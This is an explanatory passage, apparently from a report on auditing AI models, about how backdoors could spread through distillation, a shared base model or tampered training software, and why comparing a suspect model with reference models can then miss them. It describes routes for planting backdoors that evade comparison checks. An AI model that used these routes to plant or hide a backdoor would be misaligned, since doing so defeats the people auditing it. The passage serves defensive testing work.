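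Later experiments show that a shared starting point helps a great deal but isn't essential. In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) trained many students on numbers from teachers that preferred a certain animal, and control students on numbers from unbiased models. The table shows how many students gave the animal a higher probability than any control did, and the median gain among those students. Pythia and OLMo are separately developed families of language models.

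| Relation between teacher and student | Students above every control | Median gain among them (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| Same Pythia model | 97% | 35.3 |
| Same starting weights, different data order | 47% | 6.0 |
| Different starting weights, same data order | 16% | 1.9 |
| Different starting weights and data order | 19% | 0.8 |
| Different sizes of Pythia | 18% | 1.9 |
| One Pythia and one OLMo | 14% | 2.5 |

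Part of the signal can be as simple as how often each number appears. When Tang and colleagues replaced the teacher's numbers with random ones drawn at the same frequencies, Pythia students still acquired 40 to 92 percent of the preference.

These were small models learning to prefer an animal, which is much simpler than obeying a secret trigger. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) cites other work that transferred backdoors this way. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) presents a method for blocking subliminal transfer, but the method assumes the teacher shows the trait consistently across tasks. The paper leaves traits that appear only under certain conditions, such as backdoors, to future work.

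Shared flaws are a concern for Christiano and colleagues' defense, which trains fresh copies on the suspect model's answers. Their proof covers learning algorithms with guaranteed accuracy, and ordinary training of a large network has no such guarantee. If the bank started its copies from the suspect model's base, they might inherit the backdoor even from answers that never contained the trigger. Tang and colleagues' results suggest that starting from unrelated weights would greatly reduce this risk.

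### Shared tools and suppliers

One altered compiler like Thompson's could put the same backdoor into every system that used it, which is why diverse double-compiling needs a second compiler. Developers of neural networks also share tools, including training software, random number generators and rented servers.

The trainer plants Goldwasser and colleagues' Fourier-features backdoor entirely through the random numbers used in training. If several developers used the same tampered random number generator, one secret vector could change the decisions of all their models. Comparing these models with one another, or with honestly trained ones, would show nothing unusual.

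Tampered software would also undermine Jia and colleagues' replicated training, which assumes that malicious servers don't collude. Servers running the same tampered software could all plant the same backdoor without their owners knowing, and a server with clean software might then appear to be the malicious one.

The evidence for this route in machine learning is weaker than for a shared base model. Thompson demonstrated it on a compiler, and the rest is inference from how the constructions work.

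### What a common cause does to the odds

Suppose each of three reference models has a 10 percent chance of having the same backdoor as the suspect model. If these chances are independent, all three have it with probability 0.1³, or one in 1,000. Now add a 5 percent chance of a common cause, such as a poisoned web page, that gives the backdoor to every model. The probability that all three have it becomes

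0.05 + 0.95 × 0.001 ≈ 0.051,

which is 51 times as high. Adding more references hardly helps.

| Number of references | All have the backdoor, independent causes only | All have the backdoor, with a 5 percent common cause |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 14.5% |
| 2 | 1% | 5.95% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 5.10% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 5.00% |
| 10 | 0.00000001% | 5.00% |

The risk is even greater when the suspect model has the backdoor. If the suspect faces the same risks as the references, it has the backdoor with probability 14.5 percent, and it shares the backdoor with all three references with probability 5.01 percent. Comparing it with the references would therefore miss the backdoor in about 35 percent of backdoored suspects. Without the common cause, the comparison would miss it in one of every 1,000.

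This calculation assumes that Snoogle is as likely as anyone else to be a victim. If Snoogle planted the backdoor itself, the reference models probably don't have it. Comparison is therefore much better at catching a dishonest supplier than an attack on something that all the suppliers use.

Measuring correlations between pairs of models can't rule out a common cause. Chen (2026) proves in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* that groups of models with identical error rates and identical pairwise correlations can differ in how often all of their models fail together. For example, suppose that each of three models has a 10 percent chance of having a backdoor, and that any two have a 1 percent chance of both having it. The pairwise correlations are then zero, just as they would be if the models were independent. But the chance that all three have the backdoor could be as low as zero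 or as high as 1 percent, ten times what independence predicts.

Chen also found such an excess in practice. On 5.2 percent of a set of mathematics problems, every one of the 67 models in the study was wrong, while a statistical model based on their pairwise correlations predicted 2.3 percent. The finding rests on only 17 problems, so the true rate could be from 3 to 8 percent.

### Choosing a more independent reference

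A tester can make a shared backdoor less likely by choosing a reference model with a different base model, older training data, no distillation from models related to the suspect model, and different training software. Each change removes one possible common cause, but it also tends to make the models less alike, so they disagree more often even when neither has a backdoor.

Chang and colleagues' measurements of jailbreaks suggest that most of this loss comes from giving up a shared pretraining run. A tester who had already given that up would lose little more by also changing the data, since doing so raised the unexplained variation between two models' failure rates only from 34 to 39 percent.

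A less capable reference may also be more independent. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) studied models that judge which of two answers is better. Errors correlated at 0.42 between leading models from different companies, but at only 0.07 between those models and judges with openly released weights. But an open judge that was right 80 percent of the time would disagree with a leading one on about 25 percent of cases, compared with about 11 percent for two leading judges that were each right 89 percent of the time. Detecting a one-point rise in disagreement would therefore take about 14,600 queries with the open judge, instead of 7,900 with a second leading one, even if the tester knew the normal rate exactly.

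Because its task is narrow, the bank can train a simple classifier on its own loan records, with no web text, base model or teacher model. This classifier would probably be less accurate than Snoogle's and produce more false alarms in live comparison, but it would have few ways to acquire the same backdoor. A buyer of a general language model has no equally cheap alternative.

Close and distant references are useful for different things, so it makes sense to keep their results separate. Comparing the suspect with models fine-tuned from the same base can reveal small changes that Snoogle made. Comparing it with an unrelated model can expose a backdoor in the base itself, but the effect has to be large enough to stand out from the extra disagreement between unrelated models, and the trigger may have to appear in the test inputs.

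Tests on ordinary inputs can help a tester reject obviously related references, such as the pair that shared 99.87 percent of their wrong answers, but they can't establish that two models respond independently to a rare trigger. Butler and Finelli similarly argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that when software must almost never fail, experiments can't justify assuming that separately written versions fail independently at such low rates. Two models could disagree on thousands of ordinary questions and still share a backdoor. To judge that risk, a tester has to know where each model's data, starting weights and software came from, which developers of proprietary models often don't disclose.
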